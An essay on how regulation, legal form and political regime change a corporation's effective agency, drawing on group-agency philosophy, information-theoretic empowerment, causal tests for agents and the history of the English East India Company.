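# How law and political regime change the power of corporations, and what this means for AI companies

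## What does it mean to say that a corporation's agency depends on its setting?

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single holder of property, contracts and debts, separate from the people who own it or work for it. What it can do depends on its own money, staff and know-how, and on its setting, meaning the laws, enforcement, competitors and political regime it acts under. A corporation's effective agency in a given setting is how far it can bring about outcomes it has chosen itself.

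Suppose the directors of a fertiliser company want to close the oldest of its three factories and build a replacement. In the first case, the company operates in a lightly regulated market, where the state enforces property rights and contracts but sets few limits on what firms do. The directors need a site, a loan and buyers. They can dismiss the old workforce at short notice and dump waste in the river. If anything stops them, it is probably a bank that refuses the loan or a competitor with a cheaper product.

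In a densely regulated democracy, the same directors apply for building and environmental permits, consult the employees before the closure, and perhaps answer to a competition authority. The project takes years longer, and they may drop it. But if a ministry refuses a permit on grounds not found in the law, the company can sue and win.

In a totalitarian state, a planning office tells the directors to keep the old factory open and to make explosives instead of fertiliser. The company gets raw materials and a guaranteed buyer, and the police deal with strikers. The directors cannot refuse, and they may lose their positions if they try.

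People naturally say that a company decides in a market, bargains in a democracy and obeys in a totalitarian state. In saying so, they assume that a company can make decisions at all, which some philosophers deny.

### Can a company be an agent?

*Group agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people who compose them. Its account rests on a general definition of an agent that does not mention human beings. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives a version of this definition in which an agent is an entity, within some environment, that has representations, or "beliefs", about how things are, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. The fertiliser company's beliefs would be the forecasts and accounts that the board adopts, its goals would be those in the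 business plan, and its capacity to act would consist of factories, staff and credit.

These conditions are easy to meet. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that even a thermostat can count as meeting them, and places agents on a spectrum from very basic to extremely complex. (The definition also fits AI systems, which is why List compares them with groups.) Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, also requires an agent to keep pursuing its goals when circumstances change. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together and succeed, but nothing determines what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, because it has no procedure for making plans. A corporation has such a procedure, which stays in place when its staff change.

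The argument that group agents exist has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot explain what certain organised groups do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. Economists, for instance, model the firm as an agent that pursues profit, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of self-interested rationality better than any human being does. The second premise is that if a scientific explanation requires some property, we have provisional grounds to believe the property is real, as we do with gravity. A crowd of pedestrians does not count as a group agent by this standard, because ascribing a mind to it does not help explain its movements. List thinks that strikers do not count either, because the agents in a strike are still the individual workers.

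The obvious reply is that all this is shorthand. When people say that the company wants to expand, they mean that its managers do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, called such ways of speaking "plainly metaphorical". List and Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting, which Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets out in order to attack the conclusion they draw from it. Moved into the fertiliser company's boardroom, it looks like this:

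| | Demand will rise | If demand rises, the new factory will pay | The new factory will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's opinions are consistent but the majority's are not, so the board needs a rule for deciding. If it votes on the two reasons and derives the conclusion from them, the company builds, although two of its three directors expect a loss. If it votes on the conclusion alone, the company does not build. The directors hold the same opinions in both cases, so these alone do not determine what the company does. List gives a starker example, in which three judges all think a defendant is not liable, each for a reason the other two reject. If they vote on the reasons, the court finds the defendant liable.

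List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, weigh all members equally, settle each question only by the members' judgments on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent result. They conclude that a group that stays consistent must to some degree form its own judgments.

Moen accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion, because people can anticipate the effect of the rules and vote strategically. Suppose the board votes on reasons. Director C, who expects the factory to lose money, can block it by pretending to doubt the second reason, which turns the majority against that reason. Whoever decides which questions come to a vote has even more influence. On this view, the outcome comes from individuals pursuing their own aims within a set of rules, and there is no need to posit a separate group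 mind. An older objection reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, credits the philosopher Velasquez with the strongest sustained version of it. Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that it has intentions only "as if", because only individual people have conscious minds in which an intention could reside.

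Moen seems right that individuals have more control than the voting table alone shows. It is less clear that we can therefore do without the company-level explanation. An outsider trying to predict whether the factory will be built will usually do better by looking at the company's finances and decision rules than by guessing at Director C's private motives. Moen also grants that group agency can be a useful fiction for explaining and predicting what people do together.

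To compare settings, we only need to define a group agent as an organised collective whose behaviour is best explained by goals and beliefs of its own. A reader who sides with Moen can take "the company's goals" to mean the goals of whoever controls its decisions, and nearly every comparison between settings still holds. The two camps agree about groups controlled by a dictator. Moen notes that such a group's attitudes are simply the dictator's, and List and Pettit's voting argument gives no reason to deny this, since a group with a dictator has no conflicting majorities to reconcile.

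### Legal persons

Being a group agent is different from being a legal person, although large corporations are usually both. A legal person is anything the law recognises as able to hold rights and duties. Fourie, following the legal theorist Ngaire Naffine, describes legal personhood as a "formal and neutral legal device". Something can be a legal person without having beliefs or goals. Fourie also distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A small child is a legal person and can own a house, but generally cannot sign a contract to sell it.

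Legal personhood is distinct from group agency. A shell company that exists only to hold one building for its owner is a legal person with no goals beyond the owner's, while an unregistered political club with officers, a treasury and a programme may be a group agent that the law does not recognise. The distinction matters for the imagined company in the totalitarian state, which could stay on the register, keep its private shareholders and go on signing contracts while somebody else made all of its decisions. The survival of private companies on paper is therefore weak evidence about who was running them.

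### Four dimensions of effective agency

"More powerful" can mean several things when the subject is a corporation, and a good deal of argument about corporate power goes wrong because one side means one of them and the other side another. Four dimensions keep them apart:

- Option range is the set of different outcomes a corporation can bring about. A fertiliser company that may export has a wider range than one that may sell only at home.
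- Self-direction is how far the corporation, and not the state or another body, sets its goals. A board that can give up fertiliser and go into paint has a lot of it.
- Power over others is the ability to decide matters for workers, customers, rivals or officials against their will. The only employer in a remote town can cut wages and lose few workers.
- Security is how far a corporation can rely on its choices and gains not being overturned arbitrarily. A company that can go to court and recover a factory from the ministry that seized it is secure.

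Security in this sense does not protect a company from competition. If a company loses its customers to a better product, nobody has arbitrarily overturned anything.

The four can move in opposite directions. In the totalitarian state the fertiliser company has almost no self-direction, yet its power over its workers may be greater than in either of the other places, because they cannot strike and perhaps cannot leave. It is hard to say whether its option range is larger or smaller. The directors can no longer choose what to make, but with the state's money and materials they might build a plant that no bank would have financed. In the regulated democracy the company has fewer options than in the lightly regulated market, but it may have more security if the detailed rules that restrict it also bind the officials who apply them. Formal measures of agency exist, but a single score would hide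 these trade-offs.

### Kinds of regime

The imagined company's three locations differ in how much law applies to business and in what kind of government enforces it. The two can vary separately. A democracy may regulate heavily or lightly, and a dictatorship may leave most businesses alone.

The usual vocabulary for undemocratic governments comes from the political scientist Juan Linz. In 1964, when his colleagues recognised two stable kinds of political system, democratic and totalitarian, he argued that Franco's Spain was neither. Linz and Stepan repeat his definition of an authoritarian regime in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*. Such a regime permits limited political pluralism, has no elaborate guiding ideology, seldom mobilises the population, and has a leader or small group who rule "within formally ill-defined limits but actually quite predictable ones". A totalitarian regime has eliminated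 almost all independent political, economic and social life. It has a utopian ideology, pushes people into organisations it has created, and has a leader whose power has no known limits, which puts even the most senior officials in danger. Of the nine members of Stalin's Politburo in 1930, five had disappeared or died by shooting by 1937.

Two differences between authoritarian and totalitarian governments matter most to a company. Unlike totalitarian governments, authoritarian ones often leave in place an extensive private economy that existed before they took power, and they act predictably enough for a business to plan around.

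Predictability can also vanish while private business remains. Linz and Stepan use the term "sultanism" for extreme personal rule, with the Dominican Republic under Trujillo and the Philippines under Marcos among their examples. Private firms survive under such rule, but their economic success depends on a personal relationship with the ruler, who can intervene against anyone at any time. A favoured company might have a wide range of options and great power over its rivals but still have no security.

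The definitions used from here on are simpler than Linz's. An authoritarian regime is a government not answerable to free elections or independent courts that still tolerates some independent organisations. A totalitarian regime is a government that claims authority over every organisation and tries to direct them all to its own ends. The second definition includes the word "tries" because whether any totalitarian state contained many independent firms is a question for historians and should not be settled by definition. Linz and Stepan's definition rules out such a state, because they define the totalitarian type by what it has achieved, including the near-disappearance of economic pluralism. Linz's own work does not answer the historical question. In *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, he explained that he had deliberately left the economy out of his original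 study because it needed a different expertise and probably another book.

These are ideal types, and real governments mix them. Linz described Fascist Italy as "arrested totalitarianism", because the monarchy, the army and the church limited what the fascists could do, though he added that later research might suggest the regime was more totalitarian than that. He saw sultanistic tendencies in Ceaușescu's Romania and in North Korea, both of which he would otherwise have classed as totalitarian. Regimes also change. Linz quotes the historian François Furet's judgment that Nazi Germany was less totalitarian in 1937 than in 1942, so a German company's setting changed over those five years even if the company stayed in the same place.

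Such shifts are common now. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. In V-Dem's scheme, a liberal democracy has free elections, equality before the law, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive (Our World in Data, 2026). Those constraints are much of what a company relies on when it sues a ministry. V-Dem does not set out to measure how governments treat firms, however, so a change of class is a reason to examine how secure companies are in a country, but it does not show that their security has changed.

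### The claim to test

The claim ordinarily means that the setting changes what a corporation can do. Hardly anyone would deny that, but the size of the changes is uncertain, as is the direction in which each of the four dimensions moves.

The most extreme version of the claim is that a setting can determine whether a corporation is still a separate agent. Coercion alone would not show that it has stopped being one. A person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is still an agent, with beliefs and goals but very few good options. Pettit similarly argues that members of a group must knowingly play their parts but need not do so voluntarily. Workers who join a company because they would otherwise starve still belong to it. A company under orders might likewise remain an agent with very few options. It would probably bear less responsibility for what it did, since responsibility on List's account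 requires real alternatives and control over the choice.

Pettit's demand for flexibility suggests that we can tell a coerced agent from a mere instrument by looking at what it does when its orders leave it a choice. Suppose the planning office fixes the quantity of explosives but not the method, or sends its instructions late. If the directors use that freedom to protect profits, hoard materials or prepare for a return to fertiliser, the company still has goals of its own, and nobody could predict its conduct from the planners' goals alone. If they always do what the planners would have wanted, and would go on doing so however circumstances changed, then the state's goals explain the company's behaviour, and the company has become part of the state under a separate name.

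## Can a corporation's degree of agency be measured?

A corporation's degree of agency can be measured to some extent. Researchers who study robots and AI systems use a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's choices can change what happens next. They also have an experimental test for whether something is an agent and, if so, what it is pursuing. Both apply to corporations, although each leaves out something important.

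### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that any creature might usefully seek. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. The simplest way to measure options is to count the available actions, and players of the board game Othello do roughly this when they prefer positions with more legal moves. But different actions can have the same result, such as turning a page with the left hand or the right, and the same action can have different results on different days.

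Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the world as a communication line. The agent sends a message by choosing an action, and the message arrives as whatever happens next. Empowerment is the capacity of this line, the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state of the surroundings afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits an observer would learn about A from seeing only S′. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information depends on p(a), how often the agent takes each action, so the formula uses the p(a) that makes it largest. If each action reliably leads to its own outcome, the result is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. In the 2005 version, S′ is what the agent's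 own sensors register, so pollution that nobody at a company measures would not count. Some later versions let S′ be the state of the world, which is better for corporations.

Suppose the fertiliser company has eight possible actions, each of which reliably leads to a different outcome. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a law bans four of the actions, its empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which fits the common view that regulation reduces agency.

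But the legal system that bans some actions may also enforce contracts. The company can now order machinery for delivery in two years or borrow against future sales, which it could not do when nobody could enforce a supplier's or borrower's promise. If enforceable contracts add eight outcomes and the law bans four, 12 remain, and the company's empowerment is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, which is more than it had with no law. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that law can raise a corporation's agency on balance. On this measure, it does so whenever it adds more distinct and reliable outcomes than it removes.

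### Arbitrary government

Officials who intervene at will affect a company's agency differently from a law that everyone can read in advance. Suppose a company can either sell its goods at home or export them, and the government dislikes exports. If the government left both choices alone, the company would have 1 bit of agency. But if an official diverts the shipment to the home market half the time the company tries to export, anyone who sees the goods on sale at home can no longer tell whether the company chose to sell them there.

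Let p be the share of occasions on which the company chooses to export. Exports then happen with probability p/2, and the mutual information is H(p/2) − p, where H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability x. The mutual information is largest at p = 2/5, where it equals 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits. The company has lost about two-thirds of its bit through interference with half of its attempts at one action. If the official diverts nine shipments in ten, about 0.05 bits remain.

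On this measure, a company is slightly better off with an official who sometimes lets an export shipment through than with a flat ban on exports, which would leave it no empowerment. But arbitrary interference does more harm than a ban when it reaches everything a company does. If all eight actions in the earlier example are legal, but half the time officials replace the company's choice with one of the eight outcomes drawn at random, empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 0.78. The law that banned half of the actions left 2 bits. Yet the company has twice as many legal options under the interfering officials as under that law, so security needs a dimension separate from option range.

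The company loses control more because officials are unpredictable than because they are hostile. If officials always did the opposite of what the company chose, whichever option it chose, the company would regain the full bit, because it could ask for the opposite of what it wanted.

### What the number leaves out

Empowerment does not depend on how much the outcomes matter. If a state fixes everything about a company except the pattern on its fertiliser bags, and allows 16 patterns, this company has 4 bits of empowerment, more than the company with 12 real business options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this problem has no upper limit. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose to give them vast influence over things irrelevant to any goal they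 might have, even when it could have let them attain every such goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that starts from a list of goals. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the agent would attain it if it tried, and the total score is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where a larger exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the agent can attain reliably. Suppose the goals are to make fertiliser, paint, soap or explosives. A company that must make fertiliser but may choose its bag scores log₂ 1 = 0, because the choice of bag is not on the list. A company free to make any of the four scores 2 bits. The choice of measure also matters in less contrived cases. In simulations of random environments, scores on the two measures were correlated, but the same situation scored highest on both only about half the time.

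However, someone has to choose the list of goals, and for a corporation it should include goals that the board does not hold today but might adopt. Otherwise, a company that the state had led to have making explosives as its only goal would receive the maximum score for being allowed to make them.

The number also does not depend on whose goals an action serves. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, so directors who are able to make eight products but would lose their posts for making seven of them still have 3 bits. Measuring influence in the other direction is not enough to detect their obedience. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a talk in which Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defined such a measure, plasticity, as the information that flows from what an agent observes to what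 it does. In a trio of musicians, the violinist's empowerment is how far her notes influence the others, and her plasticity is how far theirs influence her. A company that follows every letter from the ministry has high plasticity, but so does one that follows market prices closely, and nobody would call the second company an instrument of its customers. To tell the two apart, we need to know why each company responds.

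Empowerment also doesn't distinguish power over people from other kinds of power. Cutting wages in a town with no other employer counts as one more outcome, and so does changing the bag. The obvious remedy is to compute the workers' empowerment as well. A worker who can reliably choose among four employers has 2 bits of empowerment over where to work, and loses both if the four merge.

### A test for what the company is pursuing

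*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change how it decides if its actions had different effects. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew this, it would probably choose another price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

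To run the test, an experimenter changes how actions lead to outcomes, makes sure the candidate knows, and watches whether its rule for deciding changes. The experimenter then cuts the link between the decision and its effects. An agent should then stop adapting, because its decision no longer affects anything. A similar cut separates goals from means. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse that crosses ice to reach cheese. The mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the position is a means and the cheese is the goal.

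Suppose a fertiliser company is under orders to make explosives, and an investigator could change how much explosives earn without changing the quota or the rewards for meeting it. If the directors respond by moving workers or hiding stock, they are pursuing profit. Now suppose enforcement of the quota stopped, so that nobody checked it or was dismissed for missing it. If the directors return to making fertiliser, they had been meeting the quota only as a means to something else. If they keep meeting it, and find new methods whenever that becomes harder, the quota has become the company's own goal. Historians cannot run these experiments, but they can sometimes use a sudden change in prices or enforcement instead.

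A company can still be an agent, rather than an instrument, when the state overrides its decisions. Kenton and colleagues also model an agent whose choices a human can override, and it still counts as an agent under their test because it generally does better by taking the chance of an override into account. A company that asks for twice the steel it needs, because it expects the ministry to halve every request, is behaving like an agent. State overrides, which have occurred in totalitarian economies, lower a company's empowerment but can leave its goals unchanged.

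A company that the state governs by scoring it is harder to classify. Actor-critic, a common design for learning software, has the same structure. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor seeks a high prediction and the critic an accurate one, so neither pursues the reward itself. Under the causal test, these are two agents, yet the whole system behaves like one agent seeking reward. Kenton and colleagues offered the one-agent model as an accurate but coarser description, without proving it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves, for a one-step version, that this model correctly predicts the effect of each intervention that has a counterpart in the detailed model.

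In a company under state planning, the directors correspond to the actor and the planning office to the critic. The directors want a high score, and the office wants that score to reflect what the state actually gains. If the office scores accurately, the two should behave like a single agent with the state's goals, making the company the state's instrument. If the office scores output by weight and the directors respond by making heavy, useless goods, the single-agent model makes false predictions, and we have to treat the company as a separate agent again. Accurate measurement therefore helps a state turn a company into its instrument, and force alone may not be enough.

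A company could also never adapt on its own, while the ministry rewrites its charter whenever conditions change. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats with the same limitation. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adjust, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Likewise, the company would be an agent only in combination with its ministry.

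*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) builds a graded account of agency on Kenton's definition, in which a system has more agency the better it models the results of its actions and adapts to changes. The paper notes that this concerns autonomy in means, and that autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals, is a stronger condition. A company that only pursues goals set by others could therefore rank high by this standard.

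Whether a collective behaves as one agent is also a matter of degree, and Jørgensen and colleagues measured it in a simulation where five countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Their predictions had 95% less error than a forecast of no change under a voting scheme that rewards honesty, and 89% less when the median voter's preference won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions had 9% more error than that forecast. The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but it suggests that even a corporation with large factories may hardly be a group agent if its decisions fall to whichever official is on duty.

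### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

The causal test's result depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model, a weakness that its inventors partly acknowledge. An investigator who records the company's sales but leaves out its profits will find that the company pursues sales. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for its rules, and that the algorithm may find an agent in only one version.

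Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a standard definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment that the system itself does not determine, and they call the set of these commitments a reference frame.

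The source of a company's action depends on where we draw the company's boundary. An instruction from government officials who sit on the board is an internal decision if the boundary includes them and outside pressure if it doesn't. Goals are also hard to identify, because a company that never leaves the fertiliser business might be devoted to fertiliser or simply unable to change. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which could be described as having that goal. And a company that raises output by a fixed formula whenever prices rise is adaptive if we look at its output but not if we look at its formula.

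Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency depend on perspective instead of the system, so it could not be an objective feature of anything. They propose to look at how a system handles information. A simple thermostat turns inputs directly into outputs. Other systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule. In a third kind, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own past activity, which they regard as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency.

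A company that rewrites its planning methods after a bad year meets the condition. But presumably nearly every working company meets it under any regime, so it is little use for comparing settings. The condition also still depends on a frame, because somebody has to decide what counts as the company's inputs, outputs and internal state. Kagan and colleagues note that boundaries blur when one system operates inside a larger one.

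Their worry about objectivity is probably too strong in any case. As *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) points out, energy is defined only relative to a reference frame and information only relative to a prior. A theory therefore has to state its frame, but the quantity is still real. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) applies this approach to agents by making comparative claims, with the same outcomes and time horizon on both sides. For a corporation, this means using the same boundary, list of outcomes and period in every setting. "The company has 2 bits of agency" means little by itself, but "This law reduced the company's agency by one bit over these eight outcomes" is true or false regardless of who checks it. If the setting changes the boundary itself, as when a ministry takes seats on the board, the comparison has to give results for both boundaries.

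Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject attempts to measure agency. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the legal context. They also suspect that talk of increasingly agentic AI helps developers blame their products. Managers can similarly blame "the company" for their own decisions. This is a good reason to separate blame from measurement, but it does not show that there is nothing to measure. How many outcomes a company's choices can reliably produce does not depend on whom people hold responsible, unless attribution changes the law, for instance when courts begin to let the company sue in its own name.

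### Is it agency or only opportunity?

A critic might accept this arithmetic but deny that it concerns agency. On this view, a corporation in a totalitarian state is as much of an agent as it ever was, but has fewer chances to act. Kagan and colleagues give good examples to support this view, though corporations are not their subject. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out what the brain intends.

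This seems right as a description of bans and overrides, since a company that loses four of its eight options can still forecast and deliberate as well as before. But effective agency is defined as what a corporation can bring about in a given setting, so it includes the setting. Empowerment does too, since Klyubin and colleagues define it as a property of the whole loop from an agent's actions through the world and back to its sensors. Calling this quantity "opportunity" instead would not change any of the figures.

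The claim that a setting never changes agency is much harder to defend. The comparison with a brain assumes an organ that stays the same while its circumstances change, and a corporation has no such organ. Its beliefs come from accounts and forecasts, its goals from a board and its decisions from procedures, all of which a government can alter. Suppose the state runs the fertiliser company for twenty years, appoints its directors, fixes every price and closes the sales department, and then withdraws. If the company had lost only opportunities, it would resume its old business once the orders stopped, just as the poker player would win with better cards. More likely, none of the remaining staff would know what customers wanted or which products covered their costs. The speed of recovery after controls end is therefore some evidence of whether they changed the company's agency or only its opportunities,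 though lost machinery and credit can also slow a company whose agency is intact.

We can measure the two effects separately by using a distinction from Hadi's account of Abel's talk. Potential empowerment is the most influence any agent could have in a given position, and actual empowerment is the influence a particular agent has, given how it behaves. A ban lowers the company's potential empowerment. If a ministry instead appoints directors who would never make anything but explosives, potential empowerment stays at 3 bits but actual empowerment falls to zero, because actions that never vary carry no information. Option range and security thus mostly describe a corporation's opportunities. Self-direction is different because a company that has adopted a ministry's goals has changed as an agent, even in the critic's narrow sense of the word.

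## Which of a corporation's powers does the law itself create?

People who want to run a business together can arrange much of it by contract. They can pool their money, divide the profits, hire a manager and promise one another not to withdraw for ten years. The powers that the law itself creates are those they could not have arranged this way, even if the courts enforced every promise they made. Limited liability, the best-known feature of the corporation, depends only partly on special law.

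### The features of the corporate form

As a legal person, the company itself owns the fertiliser factory, signs the contracts and appears in court. If three investors owned the factory jointly, all three would have to sign to sell it, and an unpaid supplier might have to sue each of them. They could authorise one of the three to act for all, but each investor's personal creditors could still try to collect from that investor's share of the factory.

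Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, argue that protection against this danger, which they call entity shielding, matters more than limited liability. Entity shielding rules protect a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. Their example is a medieval merchant with stakes in businesses in Florence, Bruges and Rome. Suppose, to simplify, that he is the sole owner of two of them. The Florence cloth business has assets of 100 and debts of 80, while the Bruges trading business has assets of 20 and debts of 220. If the law pools everything he owns, assets of 120 must cover debts of 300, and every creditor gets 40%. A wool supplier in Florence loses most of his money because of a failure in Bruges that he could not have foreseen. If the law shields the Florence business, its creditors get their 80 in full. The Bruges creditors get the remaining 20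 plus the Bruges business's 20, or about 18% of what they are owed.

The supplier now has to judge only the cloth business, which he understands, so he can lend more cheaply. The Bruges creditors can get the same advantage if the law shields the Bruges business too.

Owners could hardly achieve this by contract, because each would have to persuade every personal creditor to waive any claim on the business. An owner who obtained these waivers would pay more for personal loans, while all the owners would share the benefit of cheaper business credit, so each would be tempted to leave the waivers out. The others would find this hard to detect, especially in a company whose shares change hands every day. The law solves the problem by reducing the personal creditors' rights without their consent. Hansmann and colleagues acknowledge that this invites abuse.

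Limited liability works in the opposite direction, protecting the owners' personal property from the firm's creditors. Contracts can provide much of this protection. Before English law made limited liability the default, many joint-stock companies wrote it into their agreements and put the word "limited" in their names to warn the people they dealt with. Corporations also existed without it in California, where from 1849 to 1931 each shareholder was liable for a proportional part of the company's debts.

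But a contract binds only those who sign it. Residents of a town poisoned by a leak from the fertiliser company's storage tank never agreed to spare the shareholders' houses and savings. Only the law can limit their claim to what the company owns. Hansmann and colleagues say this part of limited liability had little economic importance until recently, and they doubt it is efficient.

Business owners can also lock in capital partly by contract. A working factory is usually worth more than its separate machines, yet an owner who fears that the others will withdraw their capital has a reason to withdraw first. Partners have long made enforceable agreements not to withdraw, although courts were sometimes reluctant to enforce them indefinitely. But such an agreement does not bind a partner's personal creditors, and it may not bind heirs. In a corporation, the creditors of a bankrupt shareholder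 can seize the shares but cannot force the company to sell the factory.

A corporation's unlimited life follows from much the same rules. A traditional partnership ended when a partner died, unless the partners had agreed otherwise, and the heirs could demand their share in cash. When a shareholder dies, the shares pass to the heirs and the corporation continues. Hansmann and colleagues cite evidence from the legal scholar Margaret Blair that preventing such demands from heirs was an important reason nineteenth-century American businesses chose the corporate form.

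Finally, a board manages the corporation. Shareholders elect the directors but cannot sign contracts for the company, whereas each partner in an ordinary partnership can usually take part in management and commit the firm to a contract. Partners could agree to leave management to a committee, so the law mainly provides a standard arrangement that outsiders can rely on without reading the firm's private agreements.

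The corporate form makes a group's plans more secure by stopping heirs, personal creditors and impatient owners from breaking up the assets those plans require. This security means the group can also take on projects that take decades. The corporate form does not create group agency, which even an unregistered club can have.

How much that matters in practice is harder to establish. In a companion article, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire write that partnership was the dominant form for jointly owned firms from Roman times until the end of the nineteenth century. Large-scale trade was clearly possible before the modern corporation. In their historical survey, they also find that firms can prosper without limited liability, but that almost no significant modern enterprise lacks entity shielding. This fits their theory, but modern law gives entity shielding to every standard type of firm, so there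 are few firms without it to compare.

### A company with the powers of a state

None of these features allows a company to imprison anyone. The English East India Company could do so because the Crown had also given it some of the powers of a government.

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its first charter on 31 December 1600, to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 others. As Ilbert recounts in *The Government of India* (1922), the charter gave them the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan for 15 years. They could make by-laws and enforce them with fines and imprisonment, and an Englishman who traded there without their licence could lose his ship and cargo. Towns and other trading companies had similar by-law powers. Unlike its Dutch rival, the company had no explicit powers to wage war or conduct diplomacy, according to an introductory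 note to an online extract from the *Charter of the East India Company*.

The English company soon gained similar powers. From 1615 it could authorise its commanders to apply martial law on voyages, with a jury for capital cases. In 1661 Charles II let it judge everyone living under its authority, send out warships, and make peace or war with non-Christian peoples. In 1669 he gave it Bombay for a rent of £10 a year, and in 1677 the right to coin money there. A charter of 1683 added the power to raise an army, although the king kept the right to intervene in war and peace.

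A competing trader named Skinner complained that in the late 1650s the company's agents had seized his ship and goods, assaulted him in his warehouse on Sumatra, and taken the warehouse and a small island from him. In 1665 the king asked England's twelve senior judges whether any court could help him. They replied that the ordinary courts could compensate Skinner for the assault and the goods, but not for the warehouse or the island.

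The East India Company got its most valuable power from the Mughal emperor, not from an English charter. In 1765, after the company's armies had won the battles of Plassey and Buxar, Emperor Shah Alam granted it the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Ilbert, a former law member of the Governor-General's council in India, calls this grant a fiction that gave the company the substance of territorial power without the name. English law had created the company and let it raise troops, but the company needed military force to obtain revenue from Bengal.

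The British state shared in the proceeds. The company had long paid for extensions of its privileges with low-interest loans to the government, and from 1767 it owed the Exchequer £400,000 a year. A parliamentary committee counted nearly £6 million in acknowledged gifts to the company's employees from Bengali princes and others between 1757 and 1766, not including a grant to its commander, Robert Clive. The famine of 1770 killed more than a third of Bengal's inhabitants. In 1772, the directors admitted that the company was almost £1.3 million short of what it needed for the next three months.

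The East India Company asked for a loan, and Parliament used the request to take control. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes the bargain of 1773 as money in exchange for the Company's recognition that the state had ultimate authority over the Indian territories. Parliament took back the Company's remaining powers in stages over the next 85 years. The table follows Ilbert, except for the clause on sovereignty, which comes from UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*.

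| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Named a governor-general and council for Bengal, provided for a Crown court in Calcutta, banned officials from accepting gifts, and capped dividends until the company repaid its loan |
| 1784 | Placed a government Board of Control over the directors |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territories |
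| 1833 | Ended the monopoly of trade with China and made the company close its commercial business |
| 1853 | Replaced the directors' right to hand out posts with open competition |
| 1858 | Transferred the company's remaining powers to the Crown, after the Indian uprising of 1857 |

After 1833 the East India Company no longer traded. It governed India "in trust for His Majesty" and paid its shareholders a fixed £630,000 a year out of Indian revenues. Its power over others was enormous, but it had little self-direction because a government board could overrule its directors. Its option range had also shrunk to administration. Measuring its agency by the number of people it ruled would therefore badly overestimate how far it could pursue its own goals.

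Ilbert concludes that when any chartered company takes over large amounts of territory, its home government soon has to accept financial responsibility and direct control. One company's history can't establish that rule, but the dates do suggest that a state can recover powers it has delegated, though slowly, and more easily when the company needs money. Parliament may have been slow partly because it received income from the company.

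### How American states loosened the form

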